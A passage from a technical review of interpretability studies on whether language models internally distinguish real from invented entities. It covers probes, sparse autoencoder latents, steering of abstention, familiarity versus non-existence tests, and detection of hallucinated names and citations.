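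Gemma's errors do not come from a lack of information about whether an entity is real. Galeone and colleagues trained a probe on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones, and it separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Names like "Norlandia" are fairly obvious inventions, and 100 questions is a small sample, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. But when they added the direction that separated the two sets to the hidden state, the model abstained less often instead of more. They also amplified a single latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but even at 50 times its normal strength, it did not change how often the model abstained. This latent was in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract facts about an entity, so it may have come too late to affect them.

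They also argue that detecting an invented entity and abstaining are separate abilities. Their main evidence is that the cosine between a direction for detection and one for abstention was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, where 0 would mean the directions were at right angles. They treat this small but consistent positive value as a lasting property of language models.

The small alignment between the two directions may instead come from how they were built. Each is the average of the model's output vectors for a few words minus the average for a few others. The detection direction adds "I" and "It" and subtracts "The", among other words. The abstention direction adds "I" and subtracts "The" and "It". If the vectors for different words were equally long and unrelated, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. A detection direction taken from hidden states, which avoids this problem,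 had a cosine of −0.06 with the abstention direction. This still supports the claim that the two directions differ, but not the claim that they have a consistent small alignment.

With the detection direction turned 15 degrees towards the abstention direction, abstention rose from 40% to 73% on names that sounded invented and from 13% to 60% on more plausible inventions. The model mistakenly abstained on one of 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation caused these gains, because every angle in a smaller trial, including no rotation, gave results between 80% and 90%.

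Nobody has shown that the default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is typical of chat models. Other groups can now look for the circuit in public chat models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that researchers have adapted the attribution-graph method for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### Do sparse autoencoders reveal more than a plain probe?

An ordinary probe is enough to test whether a hidden state distinguishes known from unknown entities. If sparse autoencoder latents matched the concepts a model uses, sparse autoencoders would be a better tool and should also make better classifiers, at least when data are scarce or messy.

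Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying which athletes play basketball and which headlines made the front page. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and used validation data to pick the best one for each task. They then checked whether adding probes built on sparse autoencoder latents to the choices improved results on new test data. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the entity latents.

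With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes were selected on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no overall improvement when examples were few, classes were very unequal or labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. This is some evidence against the idea that latents capture a concept in a more general form.

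Results on known and unknown entities show the same pattern. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for an entity latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model that reasons before answering. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for logistic regression on the hidden states and 0.859 for the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the three methods, but the latent clearly offered no advantage as a detector. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that plain probes also separate known from unknown items well in other models before the model has written anything, with an AUROC of 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. A classifier using only question length scored no more than 0.58.

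So the signal doesn't depend on one model family or tool, or on English. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a simple measure of familiarity separated known from invented cities, writers and musicians in four Polish models.

Finding the signal is much easier than using it to control behaviour. In Vicentino's experiment, steering with the best latent did not affect abstention. Removing 200 latents together had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model less accurate. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The starting figure of 8% is very low for supposedly known entities, so there may also be a problem with the labels or the scoring.

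The autoencoders learned their latents from ordinary text, without labels for known and unknown entities, yet one latent distinguished the two for players, films, cities and songs. A plain probe trained on those labels, by contrast, would have found a difference whether or not it was a natural unit of the model. However, Che and Li cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained twice on the same data can learn different latents. The unknown-entity latent in Gemma may therefore be only one of several ways to divide up the same information.

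## Do these signals register non-existence or only unfamiliarity?

In Gemma 2, the latent for unknown entities is active on the invented name "Wilson Brown". But Ferrando and colleagues identified this latent using real entities that the model could not recall facts about. The familiarity hypothesis is therefore that the latent may respond to any name that was rare in the training data, with invented names as the extreme case. The non-existence hypothesis is that some signal inside a model is specific to things that don't exist.

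Both hypotheses predict that an "unknown" signal will differ between famous real people and unfamiliar invented ones. Their predictions differ for obscure real people, who exist but are unfamiliar, and for Sherlock Holmes, who is familiar but doesn't exist. The table shows when the signal should be active under each hypothesis.

| If the signal tracks | Arthur Conan Doyle | An obscure real person | An invented person | Sherlock Holmes |
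|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Non-existence | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |

Familiarity comes in degrees, so someone who appears in twenty documents might fall between Conan Doyle and an invented person. A model could also have a familiarity signal and, separately, a stored fact that Holmes is fictional. And if a real person never appears in the training text, no signal can track that person's existence, because the model has no more information about them than about Wilson Brown, apart from whatever the name suggests.

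### Ten levels of popularity

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests obscure real entities in detail. It follows up *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, which compared well-known Polish entities with invented ones. Even the smallest model separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the comparison revealed little about what the signal measures.

For the new study, Brzezinka took 300 each of athletes, cities, writers and musicians with articles in the Polish Wikipedia, and divided each group into ten equal bands by article views over 12 months. Brzezinka then added 60 invented names to each group, following the patterns of real Polish names, and searched for existing pages and mentions to check that no real person or place had them. The invented names also match the real ones in length, and the number of subword tokens alone separated the two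 with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52.

Brzezinka asked twelve chat models questions in Polish, such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Bielik is a family of models built for Polish, PLLuM consists of models trained further on Polish text, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are multilingual. The correlation in the table is between real entities' rankings by probe score and by page views, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It covers all the models in a family, while the other two columns cover only its largest model.

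| Family | Real against invented, AUROC | Correlation with popularity | Correct answers, most popular tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.934 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 68% |
| PLLuM | 0.903 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.871 | 0.09 | 25% of those it answered |
| Qwen3 | 0.859 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 16% |

In the two Polish-adapted families, more obscure real entities tend to score closer to the invented ones, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Bielik's accuracy also rises with popularity, from 6% in the least popular tenth of entities to 68% in the most popular. Training on Polish text seems to be responsible. The correlation between popularity and score is 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM model built from it. It is 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in the PLLuM version of that model.

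Probes on Gemma 4 and Qwen3 separate real names from invented ones but give a forgotten musician about the same score as a star. This is consistent with the non-existence hypothesis, but the probes could instead be detecting whether the model has seen a name before. All 1,200 real entities have Wikipedia articles, so the models may have seen every one of these names at least once. The probes could also be relying on spelling. A classifier given only the letters of each name reached an AUROC of 0.786, not far below the 0.859 for Qwen3.

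Brzezinka claims only that the probe separates the real names in this collection from the invented ones. A model can register that an entity exists without holding any usable facts about it, and Qwen3 may be an example, since it answered nearly every question wrongly.

The signal was fairly robust to the language of the question. In an earlier set of entities, probes trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC when Brzezinka asked about the same names in English. When the English questions used names absent from the training data, probes on the Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, but those on the two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

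### Steering Gemma between abstention and invention

Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the study that abstained without intervention. It abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about people, depending on their profession, and in 3% of its answers about cities. Some of the abstentions about people must come from a general caution about biography rather than from missing knowledge.

For the steering experiment, Brzezinka used 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. It abstained less on the invented athletes than on the obscure real ones, although with 42 athletes in each group the difference could be due to chance. If non-existence caused the abstentions, Gemma should have abstained far more on the invented athletes.

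Brzezinka then computed the average hidden state at layer 30 for the well-known athletes and subtracted the average for the other two groups combined. Adding the resulting direction while Gemma wrote its answers reduced abstention on obscure and invented athletes to zero, and Gemma fluently made up biographies for them. Subtracting a larger multiple of the direction raised abstention on the well-known athletes to 100%. Between these extremes, abstention changed steadily with the size of the multiple.

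Brzezinka's pushes were much gentler than those of Ferrando and colleagues, at about 13% of the hidden state's length towards "familiar" and 39% towards "unfamiliar". Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused an abstention and wrecked the text instead. Brzezinka calls these random pushes a coarse control because they can't rule out that other meaningful directions have the same effect.

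The experiment doesn't help decide whether the direction registers non-existence or only unfamiliarity, because the direction contrasts well-known athletes with a mixture of obscure and invented ones. Brzezinka adds that it may carry popularity, real-or-invented status and spelling at once. The experiment also applied the push at every position while the model wrote, so it shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that the model's own reaction to a name normally does so. Che and Li found a large gap in Gemma 2 between what a direction can control and what it normally controls.

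### Names checked against the training text

Page views are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used the Pythia models because their entire training text, the Pile, is public. They collected facts about people, companies and products, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They then instructed Gemma 4 31B to invent replacement names that matched the background of the originals, so Peiper's replacements sound Australian.

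For each of eight kinds of fact, the researchers looked up a sample of 1,000 names in the Pile. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. A probe at the last subword token of the name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than two billion parameters. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the model.

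The probe did worst on the people in questions about places of birth and death. The invented names in this group also appeared most often in the Pile, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this overlap added noise. The familiarity hypothesis predicts the same result. An invented cyclist may share a name with several real people, in which case the name was in the model's training data even though the cyclist does not exist. The hypothesis also predicts that the probe will mistake obscure real people for invented ones, but the study can't test this because its typical real name is not obscure.

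The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure exactly where Peiper was born can say "Australia" instead of "Victoria", or even "his home town". The larger Pythia models instead assigned higher probability to specific places than to general phrases, for real and invented people alike, even when the general phrase was correct and the specific place wrong. The smallest models assigned higher probability to general phrases, possibly because these consist of common words. Giving the models more context about the person made specific answers more probable relative to general ones.

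A second probe, placed just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific or general. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information they need to retreat to a more general answer but no policy for using it. This is less surprising given that the Pythia models are base models, and in ordinary text a sentence that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always continues with a place or a date.

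### Familiar fiction

None of these experiments included familiar fictional entities such as Sherlock Holmes. However, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements from published fiction with newly invented ones in 21 models. A typical fictional statement is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and a typical invented one is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

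A program wrote the invented names one letter at a time, choosing each letter by how often it follows the previous one in a list of existing names. One set imitates real names and another imitates fictional ones. The researchers then used databases, language models and web searches to remove names that turned out to be real.

To measure the effect of these statements, they placed 100 of them before a question about whether a true statement was correct. They counted how often a model rejected a true statement it had accepted without the extra text. The table gives the median across models.

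| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, imitating real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, imitating fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

If only existence mattered, Bikini Bottom and Norminsk should have had the same effect. The difference favours familiarity, but the evidence is indirect because the test measures how a page of strange statements affects a model's answers about other things, not how the model represents a name. The fictional statements also mention real places, such as the Pacific Ocean or Rhode Island. Both names in an invented statement are made up, so a hundred sentences like the one about Norminsk may read as nonsense.

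Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on hidden states. They trained a probe to recognise true statements, then retrained it with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true. The retrained probes rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements that the original had accepted, and the difference between the effects of fictional and invented statements was less consistent than in the first test. In 15 of the 21 models, a group of the rejected statements involved rare concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". This exploratory analysis suggests that probes may also easily stop classifying true statements about obscure real things as true.

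A later study reused the invented statements without the fictional ones. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, with invented statements as the only examples of "neither". They treated the statements that the probe classified as true as the model's beliefs. The stability of a belief P is then

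stability(P) = (number of statements x for which P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over all the other statements that the probe did not classify as false, P(P | x) is the probe's estimate that P is true given x, and t is the lowest score of any belief. If a belief's score stays above t for 880 of 1,000 choices of x, its stability is 0.88. Stability typically averaged 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions.

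In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average when a user disputed them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities, but the 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11. The probe learned the "neither" category entirely from names that are all non-existent, unfamiliar and oddly spelled, so it is unclear which of these properties the category reflects. Applying the same probe to statements about Bikini Bottom would help to distinguish them.

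The best evidence about familiar fiction comes from asking Qwen3-8B "Is X real or fictional?" It answered correctly for both famous fictional entities and invented ones, but possibly for different reasons. Besides training models on one false fact each, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document. This raised the average probability the model gave to "real" from 0.8% to 11.6% for invented entities such as "orrenite", but only from 0.2% to 0.9% for famous fictional ones.

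A single signal for non-existence should have weakened for both groups, unless it was initially much stronger for famous fiction. A simpler explanation is that the model recalls that Holmes is labelled fictional and merely fails to recognise orrenite. If so, little-known fiction should be a difficult case, since few statements in the training data label it as fictional. Nutter and colleagues mention one fictional entity that their model rated as about half real.

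### Plausible events

A model might still detect some inventions by judging how plausible they are. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models represent the plausibility of events. They used four categories, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of matched sentences to get a direction, then used it to decide which of two new sentences belonged to which category.

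In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as the models' own sentence probabilities, and often much better. They also reflected degrees of plausibility. The table shows results from Gemma 2 9B for sentences of the form "Someone is about to stay awake for …".

| | People who judged it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
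|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Familiarity with the sentences is unlikely to explain this, because the directions came from sentences in four categories that the dataset's creators estimate are about equally frequent in text. So models represent something about how the world works beyond how often a string of words appears in text.

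A model can work out from general knowledge that fire doesn't chill drinks, but not whether the Beatles recorded "Turquoise Submarine". A plausibility signal might therefore separate "Norlandia" from real countries and still miss a plausible name like "Wilson Brown". Researchers also have to control for plausibility when they compare real names with invented ones.

### What else distinguishes an invented name?

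Length is the easiest difference to remove, but removing it was not enough for Brzezinka's names. Measures of length, including the number of subword tokens, separated the names with an AUROC of at most 0.61. Letter sequences separated them much better, because Brzezinka did not match the names on letter sequences or on how common their parts are. The probes outperformed letter sequences alone by 0.07 to 0.15, and this margin is the more relevant measure of what the models add.

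Each way of making names leaves its own traces:

| Study | Source of the invented names | Possible remaining cue |
|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka | New names in correct Polish form, matched in subword tokens | Unusual letter sequences or name parts |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, told to match the real entity's background | Names that Gemma tends to choose |
| Dies and colleagues | Letter-by-letter generation from pairs of letters | Odd sequences of three or more letters |

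The invented word "scencer", used in the belief-stability studies, looks like a misspelling even though every pair of neighbouring letters in it is common in English. Needle and colleagues found that people's ratings of nonwords depend on sequences of three sounds as well as two, and a language model could easily be sensitive to even longer sequences. Names written by Gemma look more natural, but if Gemma reuses the same few surnames, a probe can learn those instead.

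Galeone and colleagues report that, even before the first layer, the vector for a name's subword token tends to be shorter for unknown entities. The model has not yet combined the name's tokens, so this difference can come only from the individual tokens.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares real inventors and scientists with invented ones in sentences such as "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the". To control for length, it pairs each real name with an invented one, such as Halvard Kessler, that has the same number of subword tokens. Subtracting one hidden state from the other shows which vocabulary items each name promotes. In Phi-2, the real names promoted factually related words, such as "radioactivity" for Curie and "gravity" for Newton, while the invented names promoted only name fragments and other uninformative tokens.

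This would be expected if only missing content distinguished a made-up name from a real one. But the hidden states came from the end of the sentence, where the model is about to name an invention. A signal meaning "no such person" might be present at the name itself and have little effect on the next word.

A high score can also seem to confirm a false hypothesis. Dunn and Eida (2025) demonstrated this with sentence patterns in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*. They collected 100 English sentences of each of five types, such as passives, and trained probes on hidden states from Pythia 1.4B to tell the types apart. The probes had f-scores between 0.79 and 0.93, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

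They then used a clustering program to split each type into two groups by the similarity of the hidden states. The groups matched no grammatical distinction. For example, a sentence about a man who "bought a gatehouse" fell into one group and one about a man who "bought a postcard" into the other. Yet probes separated these groups with f-scores of 0.93 to 0.99, higher than for the real types. A linguist who had proposed that the two groups were different constructions would have found what looked like strong evidence.

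The demonstration is a somewhat unfair test of probing, because the groups came from the same hidden states that the probe then read. The clustering program divides those states along a flat boundary, which is the kind a linear probe can recover. Researchers who label names as real or invented take their labels from outside the model. But these labels usually fit more than one hypothesis. If Brzezinka had labelled the names "has a Wikipedia article" and "has no Wikipedia article", the groups would have contained the same names and every AUROC would have been identical.

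### A comparison that would decide the matter

The results so far fit the familiarity hypothesis better, but none of these studies compares hidden states for obscure real people, invented people and famous fictional characters. A decisive test would need all three groups, in a model with public training text, such as Pythia or OLMo, so that researchers could count how often each name occurs in it. The counts below are only examples.

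| Group | Exists | Occurrences in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Famous real people | Yes | Thousands |
| Famous fictional characters | No | Thousands |
| Obscure real people | Yes | 5 to 20 |
| Minor fictional characters | No | 5 to 20 |
| Real people missing from the text | Yes | 0 |
| Invented people | No | 0 |

Researchers would train a probe to separate famous real people from invented ones, then apply it without retraining to the other four groups. If the probe has learned familiarity, Sherlock Holmes should score like Conan Doyle, and both obscure groups should score between the famous and invented people. If it has learned non-existence, Holmes and the minor characters should score like the invented people, and the obscure real people should score like the famous ones.

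The last two rows control for spelling. Neither group appeared in the model's training data, so no probe should separate them, and the AUROC should be 0.5. An AUROC of 0.7 would mean the probe was using differences in spelling, and the researchers would need better invented names.

Another useful test would train a probe in the opposite direction, on famous real people and equally famous fictional characters, and apply it to invented names. If the probe grouped the invented names with characters like Holmes, that would be the first good evidence of a general signal for non-existence. If it didn't, "fictional" would look more like a fact the model has stored about particular characters. The probe might also be detecting the style of novels and film reviews, so the test should include things that never existed but don't come from fiction, such as Vulcan, a planet that some nineteenth-century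 astronomers believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury.

Random assignment would remove the problem of spelling. Researchers could generate a large pool of names and train a small model on text in which a random third belong to people in news reports, another third to characters in stories, and the rest never appear. Any difference in hidden states between the groups would then have to come from what the model had read about each name. A small model trained on artificial text might not behave like a large commercial one, but the experiment would show whether this kind of training can produce a signal for non-existence.

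## Does anything inside a model signal that the name it is writing is invented?

A model asked about Wilson Brown can process the whole name before answering, but when the model supplies a name itself, any signal that the name is invented has to arise while it is writing. Suppose a model is listing Beatles songs and is about to add "Turquoise Submarine". Before it starts the title, its hidden state might indicate that it has no further song to recall. During the title, one of the subword tokens might be an unlikely continuation. Once the title is complete, the model can process it much as if a user had typed it.

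A transformer's hidden states depend on the text so far, so they would be the same whether the model wrote a list of names itself or someone pasted that list into the same place. A signal at the end of a name can therefore only reflect how well the name fits what the model has stored and what came before, not the act of inventing it.

### Asking a model about its own references

An early approach was to ask the model again. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models list five references on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search found no match. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and the other models 60% to 77%.

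They then questioned each model about its own titles, both directly and indirectly. For the direct test, they asked many times whether the reference existed and counted how often the model said yes. For the indirect test, they asked who wrote it in three separate conversations, then had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one answer named Mark Braverman and three others, while another named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai.

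For GPT-4, the indirect questions separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question reached 0.89. The indirect questions worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smaller Llama models.

Some invented titles had consistent authors. GPT-4 produced the non-existent *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real title can also get inconsistent authors, because a model may remember the title but not who wrote it.

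Many of the invented titles combined pieces of real ones, and later evidence also suggests that titles invented from scratch are uncommon. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares citations that failed verification with the closest titles in a database. Only 6% resembled none of those titles, and 31% looked like corrupted versions of real ones. Another 58% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match.

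Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in its training. But they gave the model a finished title in a new conversation, so their results show that it can often distinguish invented titles from real ones afterwards, not that it could have done so before writing them.

### Measuring the spread of possible answers

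Semantic entropy is a more systematic version of comparing answers. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers a question about Wilson Brown's birthplace ten times, with six answers meaning Ohio, three Texas and one Iowa. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant Ohio, and 2.30 if all ten named different places. "Ohio" and "the state of Ohio" belong to the same group, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty.

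A high value suggests that the model is guessing, but a low value doesn't rule out an invention, because a model can repeat the same one every time, as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman. Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues studied also recurred in all ten runs.

### A probe that works while the model writes

Semantic entropy requires many extra samples for each name. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each subword token as the model produces it. The team includes Ferrando and Nanda, who had worked on the entity latents in Gemma 2.

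The researchers started with an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts included questions on 1,000 narrow topics, questions about landmark American court cases, and requests for biographies and for text with citations. The researchers also told the models to give as many names, dates and other details as possible, which encourages invention.

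Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, which included dates, quantities and citations as well as names, and labelled each one supported, not supported or impossible to verify. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten passages from Wikipedia. The labelling process caught 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged.

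The error labels cover more than invented names. A real name counts as an error if it is wrong in context, so naming the wrong judge in a real case gets the same label as making up a judge. Entities that Claude could not verify also count as errors. Some of these must be real but obscure, which rewards a probe for detecting unfamiliarity.

An entity can be several subword tokens long, and often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be only in the final "02". At first, the researchers trained the probe to give high scores to every token of a wrong entity and low scores elsewhere. They gradually shifted to judging each entity by its highest-scoring token, so that a wrong entity needed only one high score, while every token of a correct entity still had to score low.

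The researchers also tried adding low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained along with the probe. They trained the probes on long answers and trivia. Some training prompts concerned medicine, but the medical and mathematics questions in the tests came from collections they did not use in training. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
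|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The linear probe is better evidence of what an ordinary model represents, because adapters change the model's hidden states. The probe's success in mathematics, where there are usually no names to invent, suggests that it detects something broader than invented names, such as a general sign of error or uncertainty.

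To adapt semantic entropy to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. The measure may do badly on such answers partly because a paragraph can continue truthfully in many ways. If a passage could mention any of several real judges next, the continuations will differ even when the model has learned about all of them.

Asking the model was much less effective. Obeso and colleagues showed two Llama models sentences from their own earlier answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

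The probes are not yet reliable enough to decide automatically when to stop a model. On a test of short factual questions, the researchers stopped Llama 3.3 70B at any token with a probe score above 0.5. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%.

### Detecting an invention as a reader would

The probes also work on text that other models wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, then ran each model and its probe on the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers.

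A model reading another model's text didn't invent the names in it, so most of what the probe detects can't be awareness of inventing. The simplest explanation is that the probe responds as a well-informed reader would. If a summary of a court case names a defendant who doesn't fit anything the reading model has stored about the case, the probe can flag the name no matter who wrote the summary.

Two other patterns fit this account. Probes on larger models did better no matter which model wrote the text, as one would expect, since larger models store more facts. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm what a larger one got right. The familiarity signals that researchers have found for names in a prompt would produce similar results.

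A model also predicts each next word as it reads, so the probe might be detecting the model's uncertainty about the next word. That can't be the whole explanation, because simple measures of uncertainty about the next subword token had an AUROC of only 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B on its own long answers. The probe also doesn't seem to have learned only that some kinds of detail, such as dates, are often wrong. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, it separated correct from incorrect entities about equally well within each common type.

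It could still have learned what invented details tend to look like. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text would help measure this, as Brzezinka's letter-based classifier did for Polish names.

### Which subword token carries the signal?

The AUROCs above don't settle this, because each entity's score is the highest value among its tokens. The training method also tends to make the probe rely on whichever token is most useful, which may differ between entities.

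A signal that depends on recognising the full name "Wilson Brown" can't appear before the model writes "Brown". A real name used wrongly might produce a signal earlier. If the model begins to write "Edison" where "Tesla" belongs, the first token may already conflict with the facts it has stored.

Uncertainty about which name to write should appear before the first token. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of such a signal, a latent that predicts errors just before the answer. Comparing separate probes for the position before a name, each token within it and its last token would show how early the signal appears before the model commits to an invented name.

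### Right answers that the model does not write

A model may write a wrong name even when its hidden states contain information about the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. They examined the position just before the answer and considered only the first subword token of the correct answer.

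They mainly used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They called the right answer readable if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a birthplace, for example, the right city had to score higher than the birthplaces of other people.

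When the model's top choice was wrong, the right answer was still readable in 23% to 42% of cases. A trained probe found the right answer in 27% to 31% of cases. The same kind of probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight competitors. The right answer therefore leaves a detectable trace in some failures, but these methods did not find one in most of them. The methods also often disagreed about which failures had a readable right answer.

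Ruscio and Thompson then increased the final hidden state's support for the right token to a level typical of the model's correct answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of the failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. But they had to supply the right answer to make this change, so its success doesn't show that the model had it. Failures with readable answers were, if anything, harder to repair than similar failures without them. The change produced a complete correct answer in only 31% to 38% of all the failures, because the model still had to write the remaining tokens.

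The clearest cases of a model storing an answer but failing to give it are questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model. Copying a late hidden state from the successful version into the failed one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question.

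*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested three small models on common nouns instead of facts, giving them descriptions of 200 objects to name. The hidden state after a description was usually closer to the hidden state for the right name than to those for ten similar names. On a scale where 1 means the right name was always the closest and 0.27 is chance, the best layers scored 0.76 to 0.91.

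Models sometimes failed to name an object but could still pick out its description from several. Cárdenas Piepereit compared these failures with similar objects that the models named correctly. Closeness to the right name did not differ significantly between the two groups. Copying the hidden states from a description into another prompt, however, raised the probability of the right name less for the failures. A third method barely detected the names, even for the full set of objects. Information about the name therefore seems to be weaker but still present when naming fails.

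Both studies concern words and answers that exist. They show that a model can write a wrong name even when it has stored the right one. But if a model is asked for a sixth paper by someone who wrote only five, there is no right answer to retrieve.

### Do the probes work on other kinds of error?

If models had a single signal for invention, a probe trained on one kind of invented detail should detect others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested this with academic references. Nine models produced about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. Qwen2.5-32B, the best at citations, got every part of a reference right only 8% to 11% of the time. Author names were wrong more often than any other part.

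The researchers fed Qwen's finished references back into it and trained a separate probe to detect errors in each part: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Each probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part it was trained on, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other parts, where guessing would score 0.5.

This is evidence against a strong general signal, though there could still be a weak one that the probes didn't use because easier clues were available. It seems likely that the probe for years used such clues. It worked best at layer 2 of 64, before the model has had much chance to retrieve anything about the paper, so it may have learned only which years are often wrong. Obeso and colleagues got better results across different kinds of entity, but they trained one probe on all the kinds together, so it could have combined several separate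 signals. A fairer test would train the probe on all the kinds except one and then test it on the one left out.

Chen, Quan and colleagues also looked for neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference, and had Qwen write new references with those neurons switched off. The share of correct titles rose from 76% to 83%, and the share of correct authors from 18% to 24%. Accuracy for years, venues and DOIs stayed about the same or fell. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the gains amount to about six or seven references each.

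Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, trained a classifier on 100 sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 9B, chosen because they raised the score of a wrong answer relative to the right one. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.80 on trivia questions from another collection. The best earlier method they tested, which uses ordinary hidden states, scored 0.84 and 0.79, so most of the classifier's advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar questions.

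They also linked four latents to particular kinds of error. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, and another when it shifted numbers, for example by four years. A third was active when the model confused people within a field, such as Tesla and Edison, and a fourth when it swapped names such as Tolkien and Rowling.

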